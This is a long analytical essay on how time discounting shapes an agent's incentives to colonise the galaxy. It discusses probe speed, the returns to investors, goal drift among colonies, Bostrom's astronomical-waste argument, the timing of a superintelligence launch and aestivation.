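Neither larger rewards nor faster probes help much. For Andromeda to be worth the trip at a discount rate of 1%, B/C would have to be e^50,000, or about 10^21,700. Even at almost the speed of light, the highest discount rate at which the trip is worthwhile rises only to about 0.002%.

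So the final extent of settlement hardly depends on the discount rate over a very wide range. An agent with a 10% rate and one with a 0.1% rate would value the far side of the galaxy very differently, but the colonies of both would eventually fill the Milky Way and stop at its edge. The rate would have to be below about 0.02% for the nearest small galaxies to be worth settling, and near 0.001% for Andromeda.

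*That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), a paper on why very advanced civilisations might lie dormant, suggests that high discount rates may prevent interstellar projects, so that only patient civilisations act on the largest scales. That seems right for expansion to other galaxies. Within one galaxy, it applies only to the first step. An impatient civilisation might never spend decades building the launcher, but once its colonies exist, they can keep expanding. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (2021) assumes that expansion between galaxies, once begun, continues until it meets rivals or the expansion of the universe cuts it off. For an agent with a constant discount rate, that assumption requires a rate below roughly 0.001% a year.

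Probe speed matters much more within the galaxy. At 1% of light speed, a 7.3-light-year hop takes about 730 years, and with B/C at 10^12 the ceiling on the discount rate drops to 3.8%. Slower probes need less energy, which would raise the ceiling to about 5%, but some economists use discount rates higher than that.

### When the goods have to come home

The estimates so far count a star's output even if nothing is sent home. If the agent needs results sent home by radio or laser, the launch reach at a 1% discount rate and half light speed shrinks from 1,380 to about 920 light-years. If it wants material goods shipped home at half light speed, the reach shrinks to about 690 light-years, even before subtracting the energy the cargo ship uses.

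Suppose an investor on Earth pays for two fission probes to a sunlike star ten light-years away and expects a return of 7% a year, which is high but not unusual for a risky venture. The probes take 20 years to arrive, the collectors take another 31 to build, and the first results take ten more to reach Earth, so income starts after 61 years. The mission would most plausibly send back information, such as research results, designs or entertainment that would otherwise take energy to produce at home. If the investor values the star's output by the energy it saves at home, the mission returns about 400 billion times its cost in present value. If only a billionth of the star's energy went into things people on Earth wanted to buy, the mission would still return about 400 times its cost.

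Slower travel can turn this profit into a loss. At a tenth of light speed, income starts after 141 years, and the mission still returns more than a billion times its cost. At a hundredth, the wait exceeds 1,000 years and the discount weight is about 10^−32, so the investor loses practically everything. With these figures, the mission breaks even at roughly 2% of light speed.

*Organizing and financing interstellar space projects* (2011) reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that interstellar missions can offer investors no direct financial return, because a colony might take centuries to establish and interest would increase the initial cost exponentially in the meantime, even at unrealistically low rates. But compounding alone doesn't rule out a profit. If the colony took 300 years to set up instead of 31, the investor with a 7% rate would wait 330 years and still get back about 2,700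 times the cost, provided that all of the star's energy went into things that Earth would pay for. If only a billionth did, the investor would lose nearly everything. The disagreement is mainly over what a colony could sell. The 2011 paper describes a struggling human settlement with no obvious exports, whereas the profitable version requires machines that turn a whole star's output into something people at home want.

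The investor also has to keep a claim on a colony that no court on Earth can reach. If the colonists owe their backers nothing and trade with whoever is listening, everyone at home shares the benefit, and each potential backer would rather let someone else pay. A large government might still fund the mission. Even projects with a 20-year payback are hard to fund in today's markets, as the economic historian Leslie Hannah points out in Scientific American's *Why Would Anyone Invest in Interstellar Travel?*. That is evidence about present institutions, and weaker evidence about an AI system or a long-lived state that keeps one goal and enforces it on its own colonies.

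Suppose an agent controls its colonies but cares only about what happens at home. Each colony can use its resources to produce information for home or to settle another star that will do the same. The information has to travel home either way, so settling another star delays it only by the travel time to that star and the extra time the signal takes to return. For a hop of five light-years at half light speed, the delay is 15 years, and the ceiling on the discount rate is 184% instead of 276%. Even an agent with little patience could therefore fill the galaxy this way, as long as the information remained useful at home.

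Olson shows that the argument fails completely at the largest scale. The edge of the reachable universe, 16.6 billion light-years away, is the farthest that light leaving now can ever get. A settlement front moving at speed v (as a fraction of light speed) reaches a galaxy at distance R in the time light would travel R/v, and a signal home must then travel another R. These two distances must total less than 16.6 billion light-years, so a colony can signal home only if R is less than 16.6v/(1 + v) billion light-years. The front itself eventually reaches 16.6v billion light-years, so the share of the final volume that can ever send a message home is 1/(1 + v)^3. That share is one half at 26% of light speed, about 30% at 50%, and one eighth close to light speed.

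Everything beyond this limit is worthless to an agent that cares only about home, whether or not it discounts the future. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence concerned only with its home planet would still harvest the cosmos, to compute better plans and build stronger defences. Olson replies that such an agent would have no reason to go on once its colonies could no longer report back. With any constant discount rate, it would stop sooner, because signals from near the limit take almost forever to arrive. But expansion would continue if the settlers of each new galaxy saw some value of their own in settling the next.

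### If the colonies change their minds

The hop test applies to colonies that share the founder's goal, and a shared goal is harder to guarantee when the founder is impatient. Armstrong and Sandberg expect little drift because their probes travel directly to distant targets, so only two or three generations separate the original culture from almost every colony. An impatient agent can't send probes that far, so it needs more generations to cover the same distance. If each generation travels as far as its launch reach allows, crossing 100,000 light-years takes about 7 generations at a discount rate of 0.1%, 70 at 1% and 800 at 10%. If each generation also has a 1% chance of losing the goal, then at a discount rate of 0.1% about 93% of lines of colonies keep it through the crossing, compared with about half at 1% and one in 3,000 at 10%.

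How likely such a loss is depends on its cause. Wiley argues that copying errors need not corrupt the probes, since filling the galaxy takes about 100 billion copies, and the cells of a human body go through about 100,000 times as many divisions in a lifetime, usually without causing cancer. Engineers could also build in checks that stop a faulty copy from working. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) likewise argues that errors need not accumulate over generations. These arguments address only accidental changes. A colony intelligent enough to run a star might still reconsider what it wants, even if its original instructions were copied perfectly.

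A colony may change its mind about expanding and stay put. The physicist Geoffrey Landis modelled this in 1998 by giving each new colony a one-in-three chance of wanting to expand. When too few colonies want to, those that don't eventually surround the rest and settlement halts. Wiley reran the model with two changes that can keep settlement going. If colonies sometimes die, others can expand through their empty systems, as long as colonies last long enough that the whole civilisation doesn't die out first. If colonies occasionally switch between staying and expanding, some of those at the edge start expanding again, and every site is eventually settled.

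*Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) adds that colonies in contact with one another would notice gaps and send more probes to fill them. *Expanding advanced civilizations in the universe* doubts that any society can stay devoted to expansion for the thousands to millions of years it would take, and suggests that civilisations may expand only for limited periods. Loss of interest seems a weak barrier, though, because it would stop settlement for good only if every colony lost interest and none regained it. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, argues that selection would eventually shape behaviour at the frontier anyway.

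Colonies that spread for their own purposes rather than the founder's are worth nothing to it and may become rivals. But an impatient founder loses little if its colonies' goals drift thousands of years from now. At a discount rate of 1%, nearly all the value it expects lies within a few hundred light-years, which its own probes can reach directly.

### If replication is expensive or incomplete

Ordinary failures make little difference. If only one probe in a thousand arrives and works, the cost per success rises a thousandfold, but the discount-rate ceiling for a ten-year hop drops only from 276% to about 207% a year. Slow replication lowers the ceiling much more. With Freitas's 500-ton replicator, each colony has to wait 500 years after a ten-year hop before its star yields anything. Using Armstrong and Sandberg's launch costs, the ceiling is then about 3% a year. An agent with a 5% rate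 would never send the first probe, and neither would any colony that shared its goal.

Expansion could also stop because probes can't make all of their own parts. The metallurgist Peter Marinko doubts that a small probe could carry or rebuild the industrial base it needs. It must make furnace linings, insulated wire and computer chips, each of which depends on other specialised processes. In *What the Comments Taught Me* (2026), he argues that a factory that makes 99% of its own parts and imports the other 1% stops growing when the imports run out. The number of copies it can make equals its stock of imported parts divided by the number each copy needs.

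Living things are the obvious counterexample, and Armstrong and Sandberg rely on them when they cite the acorn. Marinko replies that living things replicate easily because they tolerate huge numbers of errors and failed offspring, and because water, air and soil supply their materials. A probe has to build precise machinery on schedule, on a bare asteroid. The cost of such a machine therefore can't be inferred from the weight of an acorn. Marinko's argument doesn't rule out a 30-gram replicator, and he accepts that engineers might solve some of the problems in a decade or two.

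Ivliev thinks partial replication is enough. In his scenario, each probe produces two or three more from local materials, with repairs, spare parts and occasional launches from older, better-equipped colonies, and there are between a million and a billion outposts within a few million years. But Marinko's arithmetic still applies. Spare parts must come from somewhere, so at least some colonies must eventually be able to make everything. If they can, those colonies can continue the expansion, and the hop argument still holds.

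If only home can ever make the chips, the launch reach becomes the limit of settlement. Home has to pay for the chips in every new colony and wait while they travel the whole distance from the Sun. Because the cost comes at the start of the journey and the gain at the end, the original test applies, B × e^(−rD/v) > C, where C is now the cost of making and sending the chips. With a 1% annual discount rate, probes at half light speed and a B/C ratio of 10^12, an agent would stop settling new stars about 1,380 light-years from home, even if the rest of the galaxy were empty.

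## Does discounting overturn the astronomical-waste argument?

An impatient agent's colonies may eventually fill the Milky Way, but the agent still loses value if colonization starts late. In his astronomical-waste argument, Bostrom claims that every second of delay wastes an enormous number of possible lives, but that people should still put safety ahead of speed. Discounting weakens the second claim much more than the first.

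### Ten trillion lives a second

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated the loss from delaying settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He assumed that it contains about 10^13 stars and that an average star could support 10^10 people, so 10^23 people could be alive at once. If each of them lives for a century, a one-second delay means more than ten trillion fewer lives. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses them, so a civilisation that starts a second later gets one second less use of the full supercluster.

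That was his cautious figure. He also considered computers that use a star's whole output to run simulated minds. If each star could power 10^42 operations a second and a human brain needs 10^17, each star could run 10^25 minds, and the loss would rise to about 10^29 lives a second.

Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology quickly, although these numbers seem to favour speed. He defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas the delays that people can realistically affect last for years or decades. One per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, so he concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. In his view, reducing this risk should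 be the top priority for a utilitarian who wants to maximise total welfare.

Bostrom assumed that a life counts equally whenever it takes place, but added that some time discounting would not change his conclusion about the size of the loss. He didn't say how much discounting he meant, and he made the remark before he turned to existential risk. In a footnote he said that utilitarians usually reject discounting, though they might have to compromise if their actions could affect infinitely many people.

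### The loss after discounting

At a discount rate of r, a one-year delay postpones every later gain by a year and so cuts the present value of settlement by a fraction r. If r is 1% a year and a settlement front leaves the Sun now at light speed, the settled stars are together worth about 100,000 home stars. Each home star is worth 1/r years of its own output, so the r cancels and a year's delay loses the agent one year's output of 100,000 stars. With Bostrom's 10^10 people per star, that is 10^13 century-long lives per year of delay, or about 300,000 per second.

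Discounting at 1% therefore makes the loss about 10^8 times smaller, because the calculation now uses 100,000 stars instead of 10^13. But 300,000 lives a second is still a huge loss, compared with about two deaths a second worldwide today. Tarsney reports that the cheapest health programme assessed by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, saves a life for about $3,000. At that price, saving 300,000 lives would cost about $900 million.

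The size of the remaining loss depends heavily on the other inputs. If each star supports 10^25 simulated minds instead of 10^10 people, the loss is 10^15 times greater, which more than offsets the discounting. With Tarsney's cautious figures for speed, star density and population, it falls to about one life every 19 seconds. A late start also reduces the loss. If the front can't leave for another century, an agent with a 1% discount rate still loses more than 100,000 lives for each second of further delay, but an agent with a 10% rate loses only about one life every 70 seconds.

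So Bostrom's remark is correct about the size of the loss if "some degree" of discounting means a rate around 1% and settlement could begin fairly soon.

### What one percentage point is worth

The ranking of safety over speed depends on how long a delay the agent would accept for a given reduction in risk. Let P be the chance that civilisation survives to settle space, and let Δ be the amount by which a delay of T years would raise it. The delay multiplies the present value of settlement by e^(−rT), so it is worthwhile if

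(P + Δ) × e^(−rT) > P, or T < ln(1 + Δ/P) ÷ r

When survival is already likely, the longest acceptable delay is roughly Δ/r, where Δ is the gain in the probability of survival and r is the annual discount rate. A gain of one percentage point therefore justifies a delay of up to about one year at a discount rate of 1%, and about ten years at 0.1%.

The table gives both results for several rates. It assumes likely survival, 10^10 people per star, and a front that could leave today at light speed. The loss at the 0.1% rate allows for the thinness of the Milky Way's disc.

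| Discount rate | Lives lost per second of delay | Delay worth accepting for one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| None | over 10 trillion | over 10 million years |
| 0.1% | about 120 million | 10 years |
| 1% | about 300,000 | 1 year |
| 3% | about 12,000 | 4 months |
| 10% | about 300 | 5 weeks |

The formula doesn't include the number of stars, the speed of the probes, or the number of people per star. Delay and extinction both reduce the same total, so making the total larger doesn't change how they compare. Bostrom's figure of 10 million years therefore holds only if the discount rate is below about one in a billion per year, however large the universe is.

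Some comparisons don't depend on the discount rate. In *Robust Longterm Comparisons*, Ord looks for long-run effects that people can compare without first agreeing about discounting. For example, cutting a risk by two percentage points is worth twice as much as cutting the same risk by one, whatever the discount rate. A comparison between safety and speed does depend on the rate, because delay moves the gains to a later date.

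Even an impatient agent may still do better to choose safety over speed. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 90% would be worth a delay of about 12 years at a discount rate of 1%, and about four years at 3%. The same gain in percentage points is worth more when survival is less likely. If the chance of survival is only 10%, one more percentage point raises it by a tenth, which is worth nearly ten years of delay at 1%. But the agent can't accept Bostrom's stronger claim that even the slightest effect on the probability of settlement outweighs any effect on its timing. At 1%, a policy that takes a year and reduces the risk by a tenth of a percentage point isn't worth the delay.

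The formula also counts only the loss of the stars. A near-term catastrophe would destroy Earth's future too, while a delay in settlement would not affect it. With Bostrom's population figures and a 1% discount rate, the stars are worth more than 100,000 times as much as Earth, so including Earth changes almost nothing. With Tarsney's inputs, the stars are worth only 0.028 times as much as Earth, and reducing the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point justifies about 46 years of delay instead of one.

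At still higher rates, impatience may no longer weaken the case for safety, because the agent values the stars too little to mind any delay in reaching them. Suppose its rate is 10% and settlement can't begin for a century. Even with Bostrom's figures, the stars are then worth only about 0.6% as much as Earth, so the agent would give them up entirely to make Earth one percentage point safer.

### Danger as a discount rate

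Tarsney uses a model of cubic growth to apply a similar test to a patient agent in an unpredictable world. He compares spending $1 million on a public health programme that gives people a total of 10,000 years of healthy life with spending it on research to reduce existential risk, for instance from engineered pathogens. The research does good in his model only if it makes the difference between survival and extinction over the next thousand years, and the benefit lasts only until some later event cancels that difference.

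Tarsney's r is the yearly rate of these nullifying events, so the chance that none has happened by time t is e^(−rt). The expected value of the research is

p × ∫ [v_e + v_s × n(s(t − t_l))] × e^(−rt) dt

where p is the increase in the chance of surviving the first thousand years, v_e is the yearly value of civilisation on Earth, v_s is the yearly value of each settled star, and n counts the stars within reach of a front that leaves at time t_l and moves at speed s. Time starts a thousand years from now, and Tarsney assumes that settlement begins then too. Earth keeps a population of 6 billion, and each settled star supports 300 million.

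His estimate of p is deliberately low. He supposes that if all of humanity worked only on survival for a thousand years, it could raise its chance of surviving that period by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so p is about 2 × 10^−14.

Even so, the research is worth more than the health programme if r is below about 0.0135% a year. At 0.001% it is worth about 33,000 times as much, and at 1% only about a millionth as much. If humanity never leaves the solar system, the research is worth more only if r is below about 0.0000012% a year. The case for the far future therefore depends largely on humanity spreading beyond the solar system, at least with inputs this cautious.

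Pure time preference reduces the value of the research more than Tarsney's r does, because it applies from today instead of starting in a thousand years. With his other numbers and no nullifying events, the research is worth as much as the health programme at a pure time preference of about 0.013% a year. At 0.1%, the rate that Stern used, it is worth about one eight-thousandth as much. The break-even rate rises to about 0.3% with a more optimistic value of p, taken from an estimate Tarsney cites which implies that $1 million could reduce extinction risk by one in ten million.

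Tarsney finds that uncertainty about r strengthens the case for the research. He thinks we should assign at least a one-in-a-thousand chance to large-scale settlement and, if it happens, at least a one-in-a-thousand chance to r being one in a million a year or less. Those two chances alone make the research worth at least 47 times as much as the health programme. But this uncertainty is about the world, and an agent that knows it discounts at 1% has no comparable uncertainty about its own rate. Tarsney is also uneasy about relying on this uncertainty to justify the research. Most of the research's expected value might depend on a set of assumptions whose joint probability is 10^−18 or less, and many people doubt that we should base decisions on such tiny probabilities.

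Danger and impatience affect Bostrom's ranking of safety above speed differently. If a patient civilisation faces a 0.01% yearly risk of extinction while it waits, a gain of one percentage point in safety is cancelled by a century of waiting, far less than 10 million years. But an agent that maximises the chance of eventual settlement already counts that risk as a loss of safety, so safety remains its first priority even though danger can make a long delay unsafe. Pure time preference, by contrast, lowers the value of settling later even when the delay is perfectly safe.

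### People who are alive now

Someone with no time preference can also have a reason to hurry. On the person-affecting view Bostrom describes, our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will come to exist, and the absence of possible future people is not in itself a loss. If nobody alive today will live to benefit from space, extinction is bad mainly because it would shorten each current life by an average of perhaps 40 years. He considers that a terrible disaster in the same broad range as poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be one important cause among several.

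Bostrom then argues that some people alive now might live to see the age of space settlement. People have forecast technology so badly in the past that he thinks it would be unwarranted to put the chance of this below about 1%. Extra wealth does little for someone who is already rich today, but advanced technology might let people use resources to live vastly longer and gain greater mental powers. If those benefits don't diminish as resources grow, even a 1% chance of them has an astronomical expected value for people alive now. But people must survive to enjoy them, so a person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk that people die of old age first.

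Deaths act like a discount rate here. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, which he models as a death rate of 2.5% a year. About 2.5% of the people who could benefit therefore die during each year of waiting. If the benefits far exceed the value of ordinary life, a gain of one percentage point in safety justifies only about five months of delay.

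In the 2026 paper, Bostrom asks when people should launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, if only the interests of existing people count. He assumes that a successful launch raises remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, while a failed one kills everyone. Safety work steadily lowers the chance of failure, but people keep dying in the meantime. Bostrom does include pure time preference, at rates of 1.5%, 3% and 5%, and finds that it can favour either delaying the launch or speeding it up.

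Discounting favours delay when a successful launch makes life longer but no better. In one case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a launch initially has a 50% chance of failure, and safety work removes 1% of the remaining risk each year. People in this case should launch at once if they don't discount, but wait 29 years if they discount at 3%. Without discounting, the 1,400 years of life they would expect after a successful launch are worth 35 times as much as the 40 they already expect. At 3%, the longer life is worth only about 1.8 times as much, so they have less reason to risk the shorter one.

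If life after the launch is also much better, discounting favours speed, because every year of waiting postpones the improvement. Bostrom derives a limit for an infinitely valuable prize. Launching at once is then best if the risk of failure is below

(m + ρ) ÷ (m + ρ + g)

where m is the death rate before launch, ρ is the pure time preference, and g is the continuous rate at which safety work lowers the risk. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the limit is about 19% without discounting and 34% with a 3% rate.

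This explains why a very impatient agent might put Earth's safety first while a moderately impatient one hurries to claim distant resources. Discounting favours caution when it reduces the value of those resources to roughly that of what the agent already has, and speed when they remain worth much more.

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom finds the focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work helped to found longtermism. Bostrom openly states this restriction and leaves the impersonal case, which includes all possible future people, for later work. An earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021), compares the danger of launching advanced AI with the background dangers of waiting. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and expected selfish actors to accept even higher risks.

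Bostrom's limit can be adapted to an agent that wants the stars settled but doesn't care who settles them. Individual deaths drop out of the formula, so m becomes the background risk of extinction, which can be set to zero for simplicity. Suppose launching now carries a 20% risk of losing everything, safety work again removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, and settlement can follow soon after a successful launch. An agent that loses only a billionth of the prize with each year of delay would wait about 160 years, until the risk had fallen to around one in 100 million. With a pure time preference of 0.1% a year, it would wait 29 years and accept a risk of 0.9%. At 1%, it would wait eight years and accept a risk of nearly 9%, and at 3% it would launch at once.

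## Does impatience make an agent expand sooner and faster?

An agent that launches at once despite a 20% risk of losing everything, because it discounts at 3% a year, is clearly in a hurry. Discounting may mainly redirect an agent's interest in cosmic resources towards those it can get early, rather than weaken that interest. If so, an impatient agent should set out sooner, build faster ships and strip its home system first. But impatience also lowers the total value the agent places on these resources, so an impatient agent can lose a larger share of that value from a delay than a patient agent would, but a smaller absolute amount.

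### What a year of delay costs

An agent that discounts exponentially at an annual rate r loses a fraction r of the resources' value by waiting a year, whereas a perfectly patient agent loses only the resources that go out of reach during that year. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimates that loss at about one part in 5 billion a year. The reachable universe holds roughly 20 billion galaxies, and the expansion of space carries about three of them out of reach every year.

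That is thousands of stars every second, but the loss takes 50 million years to reach 1%. After a billion years it is about 20%, and after ten billion about 80%. These shares are nearly the same for any ship speed above 2% of light speed. They hold if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. If the acceleration ended, a patient agent would have even less reason to hurry.

Stars also burn fuel while the agent waits, which was Bostrom's reason for calling delay wasteful. But Ord points out that stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as light. An agent that learned to use black holes this way would lose little of its potential energy to starlight while it waited.

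In absolute terms, impatience reduces the loss from delay. If a settlement front could leave today at light speed, delaying it by a year would lose 100,000 years of the Sun's output at a 1% discount rate, but only about 100 years at 10% and one year at 46%. The share lost rises in proportion to the discount rate r, but the prize shrinks with the cube of r.

Which of these matters depends on what the agent has to give up for an early start. If it gives up some of the project's safety or scale, the share matters, so an impatient agent will accept a less safe or smaller project to leave early. If it gives up resources at home, the amount matters, and an impatient agent will give up less. Suppose the first launch is a century away. For an agent with a 1% discount rate, bringing it forward by a year is worth 37,000 years of the Sun's output. At 10%, it is worth only 1.7 days. That is still a vast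 amount of energy by human standards, but the agent would choose a project at home that yielded two days' worth over the earlier launch.

### Paying for speed

Suppose a probe is sent to a star 100 light-years away and the discount rate is 1% a year. At half the speed of light the probe takes 200 years, and the star has a discount weight of 0.135. At 90% of light speed it takes 111 years, and the weight is 0.329, so the extra speed multiplies the star's present value by 2.4. The probe's kinetic energy is proportional to γ − 1, where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²) and c is the speed of light. At the higher speed, γ − 1 rises from 0.155 to 1.294, so the faster probe needs about 8.4 times as much energy.

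Let C be the cost of the slower probe and B the value of the star on arrival. If cost is proportional to kinetic energy, the faster probe costs an extra 7.4C and yields an extra 0.194B, so the extra speed is worthwhile if B is more than 38C. If B is between 7.4C and 38C, the agent should send the slower probe, and if B is below 7.4C, it should send neither.

Having to brake greatly increases the energy needed for a faster trip. With the rocket equation and efficiencies that Armstrong and Sandberg use, a fission probe that has to stop from 90% of light speed would weigh about 380 billion tons at launch, compared with 31 tons for one that stops from 50%. The launch energy rises by a factor of about 100 billion, and the extra speed is worthwhile only if the star is worth more than 500 billion times the slower probe. A star like the Sun would be worth even that much at a 1% discount rate, but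 one probe would use up about an eighth of the uranium that Armstrong and Sandberg estimate Mercury contains. Fusion rockets are far more practical. The same increase in speed raises their launch weight from 20 kilograms to about 1,150 tons, and the star has to be worth only 2.5 million times the slower probe.

The next table shows what the same increase in speed is worth at other discount rates, before subtracting the cost. The last column gives the gain in years of the distant star's output, valued as if the agent had that output today.

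| Discount rate | Present value multiplied by | Gain in years of the star's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 1 | 89 |
| 0.1% | 1.09 | 76 |
| 1% | 2.4 | 19 |
| 3% | 14 | 1.1 |
| 10% | about 7,250 | 0.00015 (about 80 minutes) |

At a 10% discount rate, the faster probe is a huge proportional improvement only because the slower one is worth almost nothing. The patient agent would pay more for the faster probe than any of the others would, because it gets the star 89 years earlier and counts the extra 89 years of output in full.

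Whether the agent chooses the faster ship depends on the type of rocket. Sending two fusion probes at 90% of light speed would take about four thousandths of a second of the output of a solar-collector swarm like Armstrong and Sandberg's, so all of these agents would choose them. Sending two fission probes at that speed would take about 16 days of the swarm's output. The agent with a 10% discount rate would not spend that much energy, but the agent with a 3% rate would, if it could find the uranium.

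Another reason for a patient agent to want speed is that faster probes can reach more galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg count 4.13 billion reachable galaxies at 99% of the speed of light, about 36 times as many as at 50%. The extra speed need not take more energy. Their fastest design uses antimatter rockets and weighs only five kilograms. Even with 40 probes sent to each galaxy to allow for collisions with dust, the launches take 2.3 hours of the swarm's energy output, compared with six hours for the slower fusion probes.

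The number of reachable galaxies rises more steeply than the cube of the speed because these probes coast, and a coasting probe slows down relative to the galaxies around it as space expands. At half the speed of light, a coasting probe reaches about 4 billion light-years. Ord considers ships that stop along the way and accelerate again, which would reach about 8 billion at the same speed. The distance these ships can reach is proportional to their speed, so the volume they can settle grows with v^3. Ships at a tenth of light speed therefore reach only a thousandth of the matter that ships near light speed do.

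When a front spreads through evenly distributed stars, the present value of settlement grows with the cube of the front's speed, whatever the discount rate. Impatience therefore doesn't increase the percentage gain from expanding faster.

An early rush for nearby stars does not prove that an agent is impatient. In *Space races*, a paper on the limits on very fast settlement, Sandberg (2018) finds it effective to expand nearby at a lower speed and use the resources gained there to expand far away at a high speed. A patient agent might take nearby stars first for that reason.

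### Waiting for a faster ship

If ships keep improving, a civilisation may keep putting off its voyages because it expects later travellers to overtake any that leave now. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, calls this an incentive trap, but shows that there is still a best time to leave. His example is a trip to Barnard's Star, about six light-years away, with growth of 1.4% a year. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes him as saying that the best departure is in about 635 years, for a journey of 145 years. Centauri Dreams' *The Incentive Trap* (2017) gives the minimum as about 712 years from 2006, which doesn't quite match.

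If the speed of available ships grows at a rate g, waiting one more year shortens the journey by the fraction g. The wait is worthwhile if it saves more than a year of travel, which happens when the journey would take more than 1/g years. A journey of 145 years corresponds to speeds growing at about 0.7% a year. That would fit Kennedy's 1.4% if his figure is the growth rate of energy, because speed rises with the square root of energy until it nears the speed of light.

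The discount rate doesn't appear in this rule. If the cost of the ship is negligible, the earliest possible arrival is best at any positive rate, so an agent with a 0.1% rate and one with a 10% rate would leave for Barnard's Star in the same year. Kennedy (2013), in *The Wait Calculation*, stresses that leaving at the best time beats leaving earlier or later, so an impatient agent that understood this would wait until then.

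Discounting does matter when the agent has to choose one launch date and one speed for all its targets, because impatience then makes it leave sooner but travel more slowly. In a front spreading through evenly distributed stars, the average travel time, weighted by present value, is 3/r, where r is the discount rate. That is 30 years at a 10% rate, 300 at 1% and 3,000 at 0.1%. Faster ships save more time on longer journeys, so a patient agent gains more by waiting for them. Waiting is worthwhile if 3g is greater than r, where g is the annual growth rate of ship speed. If speeds grow at 0.7% a year, an agent with a 3% discount rate should leave now, while one with a 1% rate should wait.

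The difference is enormous for a large improvement. Suppose an agent could wait for ships that travel at 99% of light speed instead of 50%, and that the prize grows with v^3, so that it becomes 7.8 times as large. An agent with a 10% rate would wait about 20 years for those ships, and one with a 1% rate about 205 years. On Ord's figures, a perfectly patient agent would come out ahead even after waiting ten billion years, because a fifth of the galaxies would still be within reach and 7.8 times a fifth is more than one. (This ignores the risk that it goes extinct first.)

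Ord similarly argues that a year's delay is worthwhile for a patient civilisation if it improves the chance of surviving until launch, or the quality of what the civilisation achieves in each galaxy, by one part in 5 billion. For ship speed, one part in 15 billion is enough, because the reachable volume grows with the cube of speed. At a 1% discount rate, speed would have to improve by about a third of a percent to justify the same delay. The LessWrong post *To reduce astronomical waste* also advises patient agents to take their time and then "go very, very fast".

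In practice, an agent can send several waves of ships. If ships already travel at half the speed of light and speeds grow by 0.7% a year, later ships won't overtake those bound for stars within about 70 light-years. Both patient and impatient agents should therefore launch ships to those stars now and wait to launch the rest. An agent has to choose between an early start and a fast ship mainly when it can make only one large launch.

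### Using up the home star

A faster ship can bring a distant star's output forward by decades, but burning the home star faster could bring its output forward by billions of years. The Sun takes about ten billion years to release its energy. To an agent with a 1% discount rate, all of that energy is worth only as much as 100 years of undiscounted output, or about one part in 100 million of the total, because the agent gives almost no weight to output in the far future.

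If that agent could burn the Sun's fuel 100,000 times faster, the Sun would become about 100,000 times as valuable to it, which is as much as it would gain by settling the stars at light speed and using them at their natural rate. An agent with a 10% rate would need to burn the fuel only about 100 times faster to match its gain from the stars. At 0.1%, no increase in speed would be enough. Even burning all the fuel at once would make the Sun only about 10 million times as valuable, whereas the settled stars are worth about 38 million times as much as the Sun used at its natural rate. So the more impatient an agent is, the less it needs to speed up its use of the Sun to match the gain from settling the stars.

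Nobody knows how to burn a star that quickly, and using energy faster wastes some of it. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* calculates this loss for a civilisation that uses energy for computation and radiates away the heat. If the civilisation's size is fixed, its temperature rises with the fourth root of its power use, P, and computation takes more energy at higher temperatures. The number of operations per second therefore grows only as P^(3/4), and the total from a fixed store of energy falls as P^(−1/4). Using energy 10,000 times faster yields only a tenth as many operations in total. A patient civilisation would use its energy slowly, but the paper notes that one with a deadline has reason to "burn the candle at both ends".

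Discounting acts much like a deadline. Under the same heat penalty, the discounted number of operations is greatest when P^(−1/4) × e^(−rt) stays constant, so power use P should start high and fall exponentially at four times the discount rate r. The agent would use half of its store in about 17 years at a 1% discount rate, about 170 years at 0.1%, and less than two years at 10%.

Even an agent that burns its star recklessly can spare the energy to expand, since launching two fission probes at half the speed of light takes only as much energy as the Sun puts out in about five millionths of a second. If its colonies can burn their stars just as fast, each distant star is still worth the same fraction of the home star as before. Early effort is harder to spare, because an engineering team that finds a way to use the Sun 100 times faster gives an agent with a 10% discount rate as much value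 as all the stars would, without a journey.

Building up the energy supply at home also comes before launching probes, but for patient and impatient agents alike. The collector area of Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm more than triples each year on average while the swarm is growing. Few other uses of energy could match that return, so an agent with any ordinary discount rate would finish most of the swarm before putting much energy into probes.

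Fast extraction conflicts with launching later, because an agent that has burned most of its fuel within a few decades can't power a better launch two centuries on. It has to either send its probes early, with the ships it has then, or save fuel it would much rather use. Fast extraction therefore gives it another reason to leave sooner in slower ships, and to give up on targets that only later ships could reach quickly enough.

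### Claim early, consume late

A patient agent might instead leave its resources untouched for a very long time. This is the aestivation hypothesis of *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, named after the way some animals sleep through a hot summer. Erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. The background radiation that fills space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero and cools as the universe expands. In about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a minimum temperature roughly 10^30 times lower, so a given amount of energy could in principle erase roughly 10^30 times as many bits.

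By that estimate, the mass of the Earth, converted to energy in the far future, would power more computation than the whole observable universe could today. A civilisation that wants as much computation as possible should therefore claim territory early, before more galaxies move out of reach, and then go dormant.

The full factor of 10^30 is an upper limit. At the lowest temperatures, a civilisation the size of a galaxy supercluster would take about 10^17 years to radiate away the heat from erasing a single bit. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* gives a hundred-millionth of a kelvin as a more realistic operating temperature, which the background temperature will reach in about 270 billion years. The gain over today's temperature would then be closer to 10^8.

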